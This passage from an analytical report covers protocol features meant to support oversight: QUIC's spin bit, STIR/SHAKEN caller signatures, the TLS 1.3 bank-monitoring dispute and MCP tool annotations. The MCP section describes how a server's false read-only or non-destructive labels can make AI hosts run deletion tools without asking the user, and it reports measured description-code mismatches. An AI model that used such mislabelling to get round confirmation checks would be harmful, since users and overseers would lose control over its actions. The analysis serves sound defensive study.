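The new list of versions could have ossified in the same way. To prevent this, David Benjamin of Google devised GREASE, which the IETF published as RFC 8701 in 2020. GREASE reserves a set of values that will never be given a meaning.

A browser that uses GREASE picks one of these values at random and adds it to a list of real options. For example, it might offer a server one meaningless version number, then TLS 1.3 and TLS 1.2. A correct server skips the number it doesn't recognise and chooses 1.3. A faulty server fails immediately, while its developers can still fix it easily, instead of years later when millions of copies are in service.

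Ignoring unknown values weakened Internet Explorer's P3P filter, but it doesn't weaken TLS in the same way, because a server that ignores a meaningless option still has to choose a real one.

Thomson and Pauly consider GREASE useful but superficial. It has exposed faults in some TLS software, but its value elsewhere is unproven. It tests only whether a recipient tolerates an unknown value, which is a small part of supporting a new feature. It also doesn't suit every design. For example, the old TLS version field held a single number, so a browser could not send a meaningless value alongside a real one. A developer could defeat GREASE by filtering out the reserved values, although ignoring all unknown values is usually less work. GREASE also works only if enough companies accept some broken connections and somebody notices and reports the errors.

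### Explicit Congestion Notification

When a router has more traffic than it can handle, it usually drops packets, and senders slow down when they detect the losses. Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) lets the router mark packets instead. The sender first sets a two-bit field to show that it supports ECN. A congested router changes the field, and the recipient reports the marks back to the sender. ECN works only if both ends support it and no router in between erases the field. ECN is not an oversight provision, but an oversight provision that has to cross a network faces the same difficulty.

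*ECN with QUIC* (Sander, Kunze and colleagues, 2023) measured how well ECN works with QUIC, a newer protocol that carries much of the web's traffic. Few QUIC servers reported ECN marks back, in contrast to earlier results for TCP, the older protocol for the same job. One likely reason is that operating systems handle ECN for TCP, while the developers of each QUIC program have to add it themselves.

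The researchers then tested whether the network was at fault by sending packets that expired at successive routers, which returned part of what they had received. On the routes to about 330,000 domains, or 2.3%, a router had cleared the ECN field. Another 15.9 million domains did not report marks, though the routes to them showed no problem. Missing server support was therefore a much more common obstacle than interference along the route.

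Routers from one operator, Arelion, appeared on the routes to 98.6% of the affected domains. The group ran its large surveys from a university network in Aachen, so Arelion's share may partly reflect the routes that leave that network. Still, by changing its routers' configuration, Arelion could have fixed nearly all of the damage the surveys found.

### The spin bit: a window for network operators

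The spin bit is closer to an oversight provision, because it lets a third party observe a connection. Network operators used to find faults by watching TCP's unencrypted control information. QUIC encrypts most of that information, so its designers added one optional bit that reveals the round-trip time, which is the time between sending a packet and receiving a reply.

The server sends back the latest value it received, and the browser sends the opposite of the latest one it received. Suppose the round trip takes 40 milliseconds. The browser starts by sending 0. After 40 milliseconds the 0 comes back, and the browser switches to 1. After another 40 milliseconds the 1 comes back, and the browser switches back to 0. An operator anywhere along the route can time these switches without decrypting anything.

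Equipment on the route can read QUIC's spin bit but cannot change it unnoticed, because QUIC detects altered packets. Software that uses the bit MUST turn it off on at least one in every 16 connections, so that operators don't come to expect it and treat traffic without it as suspicious.

Kunze, Sander and Wehrle (2023), in *Does It Spin?*, checked more than 200 million domains. About 10% of those that supported QUIC showed spin-bit activity. The differences between companies were large, as these results for .com, .net and .org addresses in May 2023 show:

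| Company hosting the website | QUIC connections | Connections with spin-bit activity |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 11.48 million | 0% |
| Google | 6.16 million | 0.1% |
| Hostinger | 1.55 million | 51.9% |
| Fastly | 326,000 | 0% |
| OVH | 219,000 | 60.4% |

Cloudflare and Google together handled more than three-quarters of the connections. Most of the support for the spin bit came from smaller hosting companies, and over 80% of the connections with spin-bit activity were to servers running LiteSpeed. The hosting companies may therefore have got the spin bit with their server software, without ever deciding whether to use it.

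Developers of server software may have left the bit out because they were still finishing QUIC's mandatory parts. They had little reason to spend time on an option that gives network operators a measurement but brings developers no immediate benefit. Kunze and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than privacy concerns. Round-trip times can hint at where a user is, but they cite earlier work that found this risk negligible.

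The measurements were also often inaccurate. About 30% of connections gave an average within 25% of the true round-trip time, but 52% gave one more than three times the true value. The main suspected cause is delay inside the server. If a server takes 300 milliseconds to prepare a page, an operator can measure 340 milliseconds on a route with a true round-trip time of 40. The researchers measured only the start of each connection, when such delays are worst, so longer connections would probably give more accurate averages.

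Developers who included the bit seem to have followed the rule about switching it off. The researchers looked at 12 weekly visits to each of 2.26 million domains. If servers disabled the bit on exactly one connection in 16, about 46% of the domains ((15/16)^12) would have shown it on every visit, but slightly under 20% did. This is weak evidence, because some operators may have changed their software or settings during that period.

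### Signed caller identity, and where the signature disappears

Signed caller identity, unlike ECN and the spin bit, is legally required in US telephone networks. Scammers often falsify the number that appears on the recipient's screen. STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards from the IETF and telephone industry groups, lets telephone companies vouch for that number with a digital signature. The TRACED Act required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, to make companies deploy it on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

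A signed call works as follows:

1. The caller's telephone company attaches a signed statement with the caller's number and a grade. An A means that the company knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number. A B means that it knows only the customer, and a C means that it vouches for neither.
2. The statement travels in a header field of SIP, the protocol that sets up calls over the internet, through any companies that relay the call.
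3. The recipient's company checks the signature and can use the result when it decides whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

Older telephone equipment uses time-division multiplexing (TDM), whose signalling has no place for the SIP header that carries the signed statement about the caller. If even one company passes the call on through TDM, the statement is lost, even if the rest of the route uses the internet. A later company can sign the call again, but only with a C rating, because the call did not start on its network.

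This can happen without anyone breaking the law. The TRACED Act exempts equipment that cannot handle SIP, and relay companies often choose the cheapest route, whatever technology it uses. In 2020 the FCC declined to stop them from using TDM when an internet route was available, because it did not want to interfere with routing so early in the system's deployment.

TransNexus, which sells call-signing software and collects data from hundreds of telephone companies, keeps the best running count. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of the calls its customers received from other companies that month arrived signed. That was the highest share since TransNexus began publishing in 2021, but only 33.8% of calls arrived with an A attestation.

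The share has not risen steadily. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) cites TransNexus figures of 49% in October 2024 and 38% in September 2025. The share was still only 42.3% the following April, which TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026) attributes to calls that crossed older equipment. Meanwhile, the number of companies authorised to sign kept growing, and more than 1,900 were taking part by the end of 2025, according to STI-GA (2026), the body that governs the system. The cause of the jump between April and August is unclear.

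TNS (2026), another vendor, reported that about 85% of the traffic between the seven largest carriers was signed, compared with about 20% for smaller carriers. It attributed the gap to the cost of replacing old equipment.

A signature that arrives can also be misleading. TNS found that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls were graded A, so some companies vouch for callers they should not, much as websites published false P3P policies. The grades are still somewhat informative. In TransNexus's August data, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls graded A and 7.8% of calls graded C.

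### The arithmetic of a chain

Small losses add up when a message has to pass through several companies. If each of five hops preserves a field 95% of the time, and the losses are independent, the share of messages that keep it is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.774

About 77% of messages keep the field after five hops and about 60% after ten, although no single company performs badly. For 95% to keep it over five hops, each hop would have to preserve it about 99% of the time.

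Real losses are often concentrated in one place, as with Arelion's routers. Four perfect hops and one that loses 23% of the fields also deliver 77% of them. In that case it makes sense to find the bad hop, since a general effort to improve all the hops would achieve little.

The share of calls that arrive signed also doesn't distinguish calls that were never signed from calls that lost their signatures on the way. About 55% would arrive signed if companies signed 71% of calls and the network preserved 77% of those signatures, or if companies signed only 55% and the network lost none. Better equipment would help only in the first case.

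Investigators can tell whether a call lost its signature in transit or was never signed by tracing it back to its source. ZipDX, a conferencing company active in the FCC's proceedings, reported that the originating company had signed the call in about 65% of traces and apparently had not in the other 35%. These were suspected illegal calls, so the figure for ordinary calls may be quite different, but the traces suggest that old equipment is not the only reason calls arrive unsigned.

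### When somebody wants the feature gone

Some companies may be losing the signatures on purpose. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus suspects that some route calls through older equipment to hide that they signed them. ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, and other groups told the FCC that scam calls take such routes so that fewer are blocked. TransNexus sells products that would benefit from stricter rules, and ACA's members want their own calls to get through. Neither accusation includes a count, and a company looking for the cheapest route could produce the same pattern. But the motive is plausible, since a signature helps investigators find the company that let a scammer onto the network.

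Regular use does not prevent deliberate removal. Telephone companies sign a large share of US calls, so SIP equipment handles the header constantly, but a company that wants to remove it can still send the call by a route that drops it. Thomson and Pauly set aside features that someone blocks deliberately, and their remedies assume that other participants are careless rather than hostile. Yet one of their own examples, router alerts, failed partly because some operators blocked them on purpose. These alerts mark packets for routers along the way to examine.

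The only strong measure Thomson and Pauly recommend is cryptography, which can stop intermediaries from reading or changing a message. (Encryption also prevents monitoring that some network operators want to keep, which led to a separate dispute over TLS 1.3.) But cryptography cannot make the two ends of a connection implement a feature, and they write that these authorised participants cause most of the problems. For example, intermediaries cannot alter the spin bit unnoticed, but Cloudflare did not send it. A signature on a caller's number reveals any change to the number, but it cannot stop a relay company from dropping the signature.

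In May 2026 the FCC proposed rules against deliberate loss of call signatures. Companies could no longer choose a route that loses the signature when they could use one that keeps it. Most would have to block unsigned calls that reach them over SIP, except calls to emergency and other public safety numbers, and relay companies would have to sign calls that arrive from older networks. The blocking rule would make the system fail closed on internet routes but would not apply to calls that arrive over TDM. The FCC asked whether this would encourage dishonest companies to give up internet connections entirely, so that only an older route was available to them.

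## The dispute over monitoring access in TLS 1.3

In March 2018 an IETF working group refused to add a monitoring feature to TLS 1.3, a version of the web's encryption protocol. US banks wanted the feature so that they could keep reading encrypted traffic inside their own data centres. Opponents argued that nobody could confine it to banks.

### The IETF's earlier positions

Telephone equipment makers had long built wiretapping features into their products, often because the law required it, and some telephone standards bodies had written such features into their standards. When telephone calls began to move onto the internet, participants in an IETF working group asked whether they should write them into their standards too. Close to 500 people joined a mailing list on the question, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Very few argued strongly for the features and many argued against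 them, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained in a show of hands.

The IETF (2000) announced in a memo, RFC 2804, that it would not consider requirements for wiretapping when writing standards. It took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong. It reasoned that laws differ between countries, so bodies that work within a single legal system are better placed to design such features. A wiretapping function also makes a protocol more complicated, and therefore more likely to have security flaws, even when nobody is using the function. People also tend to use effective tools for purposes their designers didn't intend.

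The memo defines wiretapping narrowly, as a third party deliberately targeting a communication that the sender expects to stay confidential, without the sender or any recipient knowing. Monitoring that a recipient knows about does not meet this definition.

The IETF took a second position after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. In *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258), Farrell and Tschofenig (2014) recorded a consensus that protocols should make large-scale monitoring harder wherever possible. They considered the motive irrelevant, because a protocol cannot block criminal interception while allowing well-meaning interception that uses the same technique. But they also accepted that some monitoring, such as spam filtering, is useful, and wrote that making networks unmanageable was "not an acceptable outcome". Both sides of the TLS dispute could find support in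 this text.

### How fresh keys ended passive inspection

Under TLS 1.2, a browser could choose a secret, encrypt it with the server's public key and send it to the server, which decrypted it with its private key. Both sides then used the secret to encrypt the conversation. The server kept the same private key for a long time, so a company could copy the key to a monitoring device and have it decrypt a copy of the traffic. The device did not slow the traffic down, and it could also decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

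A thief who stole the private key could do the same. TLS 1.3 therefore dropped this method and relied mainly on a Diffie–Hellman exchange with fresh keys, which lets two computers agree on a secret without sending it. In an example with unrealistically small numbers, everyone, including an eavesdropper, knows the numbers 5 and 23.

1. The browser picks a private number, 7. It divides 5⁷ by 23 and sends the remainder, 17.
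2. The server picks a private number, 3. It divides 5³ by 23 and sends the remainder, 10.
3. The browser divides 10⁷ by 23, and the server divides 17³ by 23. Both get a remainder of 14, which is their shared secret.
4. Both sides discard their private numbers after use and pick new ones for the next connection.

An eavesdropper sees 17 and 10 but not 14, and cannot work out the missing number when the numbers are as large as those used in practice. The server still has a long-lived key but uses it only to prove its identity, so a copy of that key no longer decrypts anything. Engineers call this forward secrecy, because someone who steals the key later cannot read earlier conversations.

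### What the banks asked for

In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy wrote to the working group on behalf of BITS, the technology policy division of a trade association that represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies. He asked the group to delay the standard until it found a workable replacement for the old method. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson (2016) answered "no" because "We're trying to build a more secure internet." He added that the banks were late, since the group had removed the old method about a dozen drafts earlier.

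The following July, *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (Green, Droms and colleagues, 2017) proposed letting a server keep its private number instead of discarding it. In the example above, the server would use 3 for every connection and give a copy to its monitoring devices. A device could then take the browser's 17 from the traffic and compute 14 itself. Browsers would need no changes and would not detect the difference unless they checked for repeated keys.

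The proposal covered only traffic inside a company. When a bank customer checked a balance from home, the connection to the edge of the bank's network would still use fresh keys. The reusable key would protect only connections between the bank's own machines. Green and colleagues acknowledged that this was a "deliberate weakening" of security. If a server handles 1,000 connections a second and changes its key weekly, one stolen key can expose about 605 million connections. But many companies were already sharing keys that lasted as long as their servers' certificates, so frequent changes would have been an improvement for them.

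At a meeting in Prague that month, Fenter, Green and colleagues argued in *Impact of TLS 1.3 on Enterprise Network Operations* (2017) that the proposal was not wiretapping as the IETF defined it, because the server's operator would know about the monitoring. This was correct under the wording of RFC 2804, but it did not help a person at the other end of the connection who was unaware of the monitoring.

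The chairs asked people to hum if they wanted to work on the problem, which is how IETF groups often gauge opinion. The room was evenly split, according to Housley (2017), a former IETF chair who co-wrote the proposal and advised financial companies. He thought more people might support a design in which both ends of the connection had to agree.

Housley and Droms (2018), in *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter*, supplied one:

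1. The browser or other client adds an empty field to its first message, which signals that it is willing to let others read the connection.
2. The server encrypts the connection's secrets with a separate monitoring key and includes them in its reply.
3. A device that holds the matching private key unlocks the secrets and decrypts the traffic.

If the client left the field out, the server MUST NOT send the secrets. Anyone watching the opening messages could also see that the connection was open to monitoring.

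### The case for access

Banks used decrypted traffic to detect fraud, malware and stolen data. Kennedy added two reasons for decrypting traffic that applied especially to large regulated companies. The law required them to keep the communications of some employees, such as brokers, in case of an investigation, and those employees increasingly used encrypted messaging services. Engineers also had to follow a failed transaction through many layers of equipment to find the fault. Without decrypted traffic, he wrote, they would have to guess, and outages would last longer.

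Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also supported monitoring access. *Better Cyber Security Problematic, Says US Financial Industry* (Ermert, 2018) reports that the centre argued well-designed encryption could have "a downside for cyber security". The centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so its support was unlikely to reassure people who worried about state surveillance.

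Tony Arcieri, who worked in the payments industry, disagreed. He called it "incredibly disingenuous" to present the need to intercept one's own traffic as an industry concern.

### Why opponents thought nobody could confine the key

The working group discussed the 2018 proposal in London on 19 March. Ted Hardie, chair of the Internet Architecture Board, warned that governments might require operators to hand over keys for traffic in their territory. Daniel Kahn Gillmor asked whether a client could find out who would receive the key, and the proposal's supporters offered to revisit that point. Ben Schwartz pointed out that an attacker who broke into the monitoring system, which was meant partly to prevent data theft, could take everything that crossed the network.

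Kathleen Moriarty, an IETF area director, asked whether the designers could restrict the feature to connections between servers in a data centre. According to the IETF's minutes (2018), she was told that this was not "a fruitful way forward", because some companies needed to monitor other kinds of client. Housley and Droms had written in their draft that they expected one organisation to hold all the keys, but acknowledged that the extension did not guarantee this.

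These concessions make the opponents' main argument convincing. A working group can write that a feature is for data centres, but the same messages would work on the public internet. The monitoring key that lets a bank's fraud team oversee the bank's own systems would also let an intelligence agency or a thief spy on the bank's customers. Even when the feature is used as intended, a regulator who reads a broker's messages would call it oversight, while the broker may feel watched. A log of everything an AI agent does for a user would raise the same problem, because whoever can audit the agent can also read the user's business.

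The opponents had less evidence that refusing the feature would protect anyone. As Fenter and colleagues noted, either end of an encrypted connection can always share its secrets. A company could reuse its private numbers under TLS 1.3 without asking the IETF. A standard would mainly have encouraged vendors to build the feature into ordinary server software and monitoring tools. That would have made legitimate monitoring cheaper, but it would also have made it easier for a government to order a company to switch the feature on.

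### How the group judged consensus

Opponents had tried to keep the proposal off the London agenda. Stephen Farrell, co-author of the memo on pervasive monitoring, argued that there had clearly been no consensus in Prague even to work on the topic. He sent the chairs quotations from seventeen other participants, most of them hostile to the idea. Salowey (2018), in *TLS@IETF101 Agenda Posted*, replied for the chairs that there had been no consensus in Prague to stop the discussion either, since there were vocal groups on both sides.

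The London meeting ended with another hum. The British agency hummed loudly in favour, Ermert reports, but the minutes record "no consensus to adopt". The next day the IETF's steering group approved TLS 1.3 for publication without the feature.

The banks needed broad agreement to change the standard, so an evenly divided room had the same effect as a majority against them. Requiring broad agreement makes it hard to add features that many engineers consider dangerous, but it also makes it hard to add features that mainly help people who rarely attend the meetings. The banks had made their position worse by arriving after the group had settled the main design.

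### ETSI publishes its own version

After the vote, Housley noted that the financial industry could go to another standards body, such as ETSI. ETSI had begun working on monitoring protocols in 2017, before the IETF's final refusal. The banks turned to another body to get a control, unlike the advertising industry, which had left W3C's Do Not Track talks to avoid one.

RFC 2804 had recommended leaving such work to bodies within a single legal system. ETSI, with more than 850 member organisations from 66 countries, did not quite fit that description, but it openly designed standards around what industry asked for. It announced its variant of TLS 1.3, called Enterprise TLS or eTLS, as "created by industry, for industry" (ETSI, 2018).

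The design closely resembled the 2017 proposal, with a reusable server key. ETSI added a notice in the server's certificate, the file that proves the server's identity, to tell clients that others might be able to decrypt the connection. ETSI's *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2019), a later edition, doesn't require clients to do anything with this notice. An optional annex lets operators leave out the notice if they have told users by other means, such as the conditions for joining a company network.

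| | 2017 static key | 2018 extension | ETSI's variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that has to change | Servers and monitoring tools | Clients, servers and monitoring tools | Servers and monitoring tools |
| Notice to the client | None | The client has to ask for monitoring | A notice in the certificate, unless the operator uses the annex |
| How a client can refuse | Disconnect, if it notices | Leave out the field | Disconnect |

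The 2018 extension gave clients the most control, so it also needed the most cooperation. In London, David Schinazi asked what the point was if browser makers did not want to implement it. A server operator could adopt either of the other designs without asking browser makers.

### Objections, a new name and little sign of adoption

In a December 2018 letter to ETSI, published by the IETF (2018), the IETF's two security area directors objected most strongly to the use of "TLS" in the protocol's name, which implied that the IETF endorsed it. ETSI had told the IETF in August 2017 that it did not plan to use the name TLS except for the IETF's own standards. The directors also wrote that the reusable key violated the assumptions TLS 1.3 relies on. In response, ETSI renamed the variant Enterprise Transport Security (ETS) but kept the reusable key.

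The EFF, the digital rights group that had also taken part in the Do Not Track talks, suggested that ETS should stand for "Extra Terrible Security". It worried that operators of public websites might adopt the weaker design, deliberately or by accident. Gillmor (2018) went further in an IETF draft, *TLS clients reject static DH*, and urged makers of client software to refuse connections to servers that used the design. If the major browser makers had agreed, ETS could not have worked on public websites.

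There is little sign that many companies adopted ETS. In April 2019 ETSI applied to register a standard web address for it, and a reviewer asked in *Request for well-known URI* (2019) whether the protocol was already in wide use. *Redefining Network Security* (Rutkowski and Eriksson, 2021), a white paper for ETSI, promoted the variant by citing published source code and projects from three-day hackathons. One project let a common network analysis tool read ETS traffic. The paper named no bank or commercial product that used ETS. It also said ETSI would withdraw the annex that drops the notice "when ETS is widely supported", so ETS evidently did not yet have wide support.

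This evidence is incomplete, because companies could use ETS inside private networks where outsiders would not see it. But besides a published specification, the banks needed vendors to build ETS into the servers and monitoring tools they bought, and neither ETSI nor the IETF could make vendors do that.

### Other ways to inspect the traffic

Companies had several alternatives, and the banks and their advisers found problems with each:

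| Alternative | Their objection |
|---|---|
| Send each connection's fresh keys to the monitoring devices | A large company would have billions of keys to manage, and some would arrive too late for live monitoring |
| Put proxies in the network that decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again | Each proxy adds cost and delay and can fail |
| Record activity on the servers and employees' computers | Developers can't predict what they will need to log, and a dishonest employee could tamper with the recording |
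| Keep TLS 1.2 inside the company | It is less secure, and vendors will eventually stop supporting it |

Most of these objections concern cost and scale. Housley told Ermert that the extra decryption would "cost millions". Large banks could probably afford that, though they had reason to resent it. EFF preferred logging on servers, partly because a company can remove passwords from a log before storing it. The risk of tampering is a stronger objection for employees' own computers than for servers the bank controls.

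The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes security guidance for companies and government agencies, tried to help companies adopt TLS 1.3 without losing the ability to monitor their traffic. In 2017 its cybersecurity centre planned a demonstration in which a central system would create the reusable keys, distribute them to servers and monitoring devices, and replace them automatically. The centre aimed to publish a practice guide and encourage vendors to support the method. It was still working on the problem in February 2021, when *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3* (Polk, Souppaya and Barker, 2021) set out a draft plan for a project to show companies how to solve it with commercially available technology.

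Green and colleagues had warned that losing the old method of inspection might slow the adoption of TLS 1.3. Its use was nevertheless widespread by January 2026, according to Salz and Aviram (2026) in *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3*, though this doesn't show how many banks still run TLS 1.2 internally. Their document, an IETF best practice, requires new protocols that use TLS to require version 1.3, so companies that keep the older version for inspection will find it harder to use new software.

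## MCP tool annotations: risk labels that servers write about themselves

When an AI application connects to an MCP server, it receives a description of each tool but not the tool's code. The server's developer can add labels, called annotations, that indicate risks, such as whether a tool can delete data. These are declarations, like P3P policies, and MCP has no built-in way to check them against the code.

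### Four hints with cautious defaults

Annotations became part of the Model Context Protocol specification in March 2025. They consist of a display title and four properties labeled as hints in the specification. In March 2026, the protocol's maintainers suggested the uses listed in the last column.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed when missing | How a host could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
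| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite things as well as add them | True | Show a warning if true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False | Retry a failed call if true |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties, as a web search does | True | Check the results for untrusted content if true |

On a calendar server, a tool that deletes a meeting is destructive. It is also idempotent, since deleting the same meeting twice has no further effect on the calendar. A tool that adds a meeting isn't destructive. A tool that emails an invitation isn't idempotent, because running it again would send the guests a second email. The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that aren't read-only.

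If a developer adds no labels, hosts should assume by default that the tool can delete data, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside parties.

The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification also requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted "unless they come from trusted servers", but each host decides which servers to trust. A host that trusts every server its user installs complies with the rule, and the maintainers report that most hosts treat installed servers as trusted.

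### One deletion tool, labelled three ways

Suppose three calendar servers each offer a tool that deletes meetings. The first developer adds no labels. The second correctly marks the tool as destructive. The third marks it as read-only and non-destructive, either to deceive users or because the labels came from a copied template. The result depends on the host's rule for asking the user:

| Host's rule | No labels | Correct label | False label |
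|---|---|---|---|
| Ask unless the labels mark the tool as safe | Asks | Asks | Deletes without asking |
| Ask only if a label marks the tool as destructive | Deletes without asking | Asks | Deletes without asking |
| Ask unless a trusted server marks the tool as safe (none of the three is trusted) | Asks | Asks | Asks |

A host that follows MCP's cautious defaults asks the user before running an unlabeled deletion tool, so a correct label changes nothing, while a false one stops the host from asking. A host that ignores the defaults asks only if the tool is labeled destructive, so it interrupts only users of honestly labeled tools. Internet Explorer's cookie filter created a similar incentive to mislabel when it blocked cookies from sites with honest P3P privacy policies and accepted them from sites with false ones.

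The third host protects the user in every case, but it gets no benefit from these servers' labels. It would ask for the user's approval even before using a harmless tool that only looks up the time of a meeting.

### How the maintainers reached a compromise

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this difficulty when he reviewed the original proposal. He thought the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but wondered what a host could do with a label known to be unreliable. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title.

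As a compromise, the maintainers kept the labels but called them all hints, told hosts to distrust them by default, and let each host decide how much weight to give them. They also made the labels optional to keep publishing a server easy. By their own account, this left coverage uneven, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

MCP's users also want different things from annotations. Developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. Companies that adopt MCP want more labels than the specification has. The maintainers knew of no host that let users filter tools by their labels. The closest example they could name was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

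*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that open-source software uses annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation, which has been described as their most common use. The paper traced an ordinary tool call, under default settings, through the code of 41 hosts and SDKs. In 39 of them, a destructive label changed nothing, because the software either asked the user regardless of the label or did not ask.

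One exception was Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding assistant, which asks the user for approval unless a tool's labels mark it as safe. The other, Qwen Code, leaves the decision to a language model. The code editor VS Code asks by default but skips the question for tools marked read-only. Codex CLI and VS Code therefore use the labels mainly to decide when not to ask the user, and this is the use in which a false label does the most harm. The count excludes closed products such as Claude Desktop and Cursor, which may use annotations more.

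### How many tools carry labels

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports the largest count. On 27 July 2026, the researchers copied the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, and requested a tool list from all 9,234 servers with a remote address. Slightly more than half, 4,838 servers, returned one, for a total of 98,291 tools. The researchers recorded each tool's labels but did not call any of them.

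Developers had set the destructive hint on 65.8% of the tools, but in most cases it did not apply because they had also marked the tool read-only. Only 12.9% of tools had a destructive hint that applied, and 3.1% were marked as destructive.

One publisher, listed as io.github.pipeworx-io, supplied 45% of the tools and set all four hints on every one. Without it, labels look much less common:

| Share of tools with | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
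|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| A destructive hint that means nothing, because the tool is marked read-only | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| A destructive hint that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| A label marking the tool as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The publisher seems to have used a template. Its usual combination of labels (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) was the most common in the whole census, at 39.9% of tools. When this publisher's tools are excluded, that share falls to 7.3%, and the most common choice is no label, at 47.2%.

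The gap between 65.8% and 12.9% is less serious than it looks, because a tool that changes nothing cannot destroy anything, so labeling it both read-only and non-destructive is redundant. The low share of tools marked destructive is harder to interpret, because many tools may be harmless and the census did not examine their code.

Yao and colleagues examined the code in a sample of 1,000 repositories from the registry. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools had neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step on the server, and that another 20% had only the label. The 70% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 43% to 88%, but it suggests that labels are often missing from the tools for which they are most important.

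### A random sample of servers

The census covered servers that developers run remotely. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, studied servers that users run on their own computers. He drew 400 at random from 7,258 candidates and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Only 195 worked, while 150 failed to start properly, 53 needed credentials and two were unavailable.

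Of the 2,766 tools the working servers offered, 58.8% had no annotations. When Afsar used the same method on a hand-picked set of reference servers and popular community servers, 41.5% of tools had none. Surveys of well-known servers can therefore make annotations look more common than they are, although the hand-picked set contained only 16 working servers.

Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had no annotations, though an earlier run found four partly labelled servers. This pattern suggests that most developers decide once for the whole server, perhaps when they choose a template, rather than considering the risk of each tool. But in the remote census, about three-quarters of servers that had several tools and used labels gave different labels to different tools, so many developers do make some distinctions.

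Afsar also checked each tool's input schema, the required description of the inputs it accepts, and found no serious violations in any of the 2,766 tools. Developers of the same servers left out the optional safety labels more than half the time. A host needs the input schema to call a tool, but it can call the tool without a label showing whether it is destructive.

### How often descriptions do not match the code

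Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared what 19,200 tools were supposed to do with what their code did. The tools came from 2,214 servers written in Python. The researchers' software, DCIChecker, worked as follows:

1. It extracted each tool's description and the code behind it, including helper functions up to three calls deep.
2. It asked a language model whether the description and code were consistent, and separately whether they were inconsistent.
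3. If the two answers differed, it asked the model to weigh the reasons for both and decide.

The researchers asked the question two ways because the wording affected the answer. In a test on 400 real tools, asking only whether the description and code were consistent caught 47% of the mismatches. Asking only whether they were inconsistent caught all of them, but about a fifth of the alarms were false. The combined method caught 97%, and 4% of its alarms were false.

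DCIChecker found mismatches in 1,907 tools. That is 9.93% of the total, or 11.2% of the 17,030 tools that had usable descriptions and code. Mismatched tools appeared on 35% of the servers, but 8% of the servers had 60% of the mismatches.

The true rate may be somewhat higher. Reviewers checked 200 tools that the software had passed and found five mismatches. They also checked 200 tools it had flagged and found eight false alarms. If those rates hold for the whole sample, about 13% of the tools with usable descriptions and code have a mismatch.

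The most common fault, at 35.4% of mismatches, was that the tool did less than described, such as searching only local files when the description also listed cloud files. Another 24.8% involved undeclared side effects, including changes to files or settings, heavy use of computing resources and data sent to outside servers. One tool described as providing weather forecasts looked up exchange rates instead.

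Shi and colleagues point out that a mismatch can be deliberate, but can also arise when a developer changes a tool's code and forgets to update its description. They did not measure how often each happens. Their study did not cover the four hints, though the same mistakes could make a hint false. For example, a developer who thinks of a weather tool as a simple lookup might well mark it as read-only, even though it saves every search to the user's profile.

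Yao and colleagues come closer to measuring false labels. They estimate that 5.4% of the destructive tools their software detected were marked read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step on the server. Including tools that the software missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%. Some of those labels may be accurate, because the language models that classified the tools sometimes counted reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

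Existing security scanners would miss most mismatches. Shi and colleagues confirmed 197 by hand. A scanner designed for AI agents and MCP flagged 50 of them, and two general code scanners flagged 34 and 5, but all three are designed to find other problems.

A tool like DCIChecker does much better, but it needs the server's source code. A company that runs a remote server does not have to publish its code, and if it does, users cannot easily confirm that the server is running the published version. This limitation matters more as remote servers become more common. Afsar found that the share of registry entries available only remotely rose from 42.6% to 49.7% between 14 July and 22 August 2026.

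### Hints and contracts

MCP's maintainers acknowledge that a server can delete a user's files through a tool marked read-only. They defend annotations as hints, which inform a decision and should still be useful if some servers get them wrong, rather than contracts, which enforce the decision. They think anyone who proposes a label that is useful only when true wants a contract, which belongs in access permissions, network controls or the software that runs the tool. For example, a company that must prevent a tool from sending data out should block the tool's network access instead of relying on a label.

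The maintainers argue that hints can still be useful in a policy engine, software that applies an organisation's rules to each tool call and can compare a label with other information. If a company requires approval for every deletion, and a tool marked read-only holds an access token that permits deletions, the engine could detect the conflict and ask for approval anyway. This is a reasonable defence for a company that runs its own servers, where a wrong label is probably a correctable mistake. The maintainers give no evidence of how well such engines work, and a person who installs a server from the internet is unlikely to have one.

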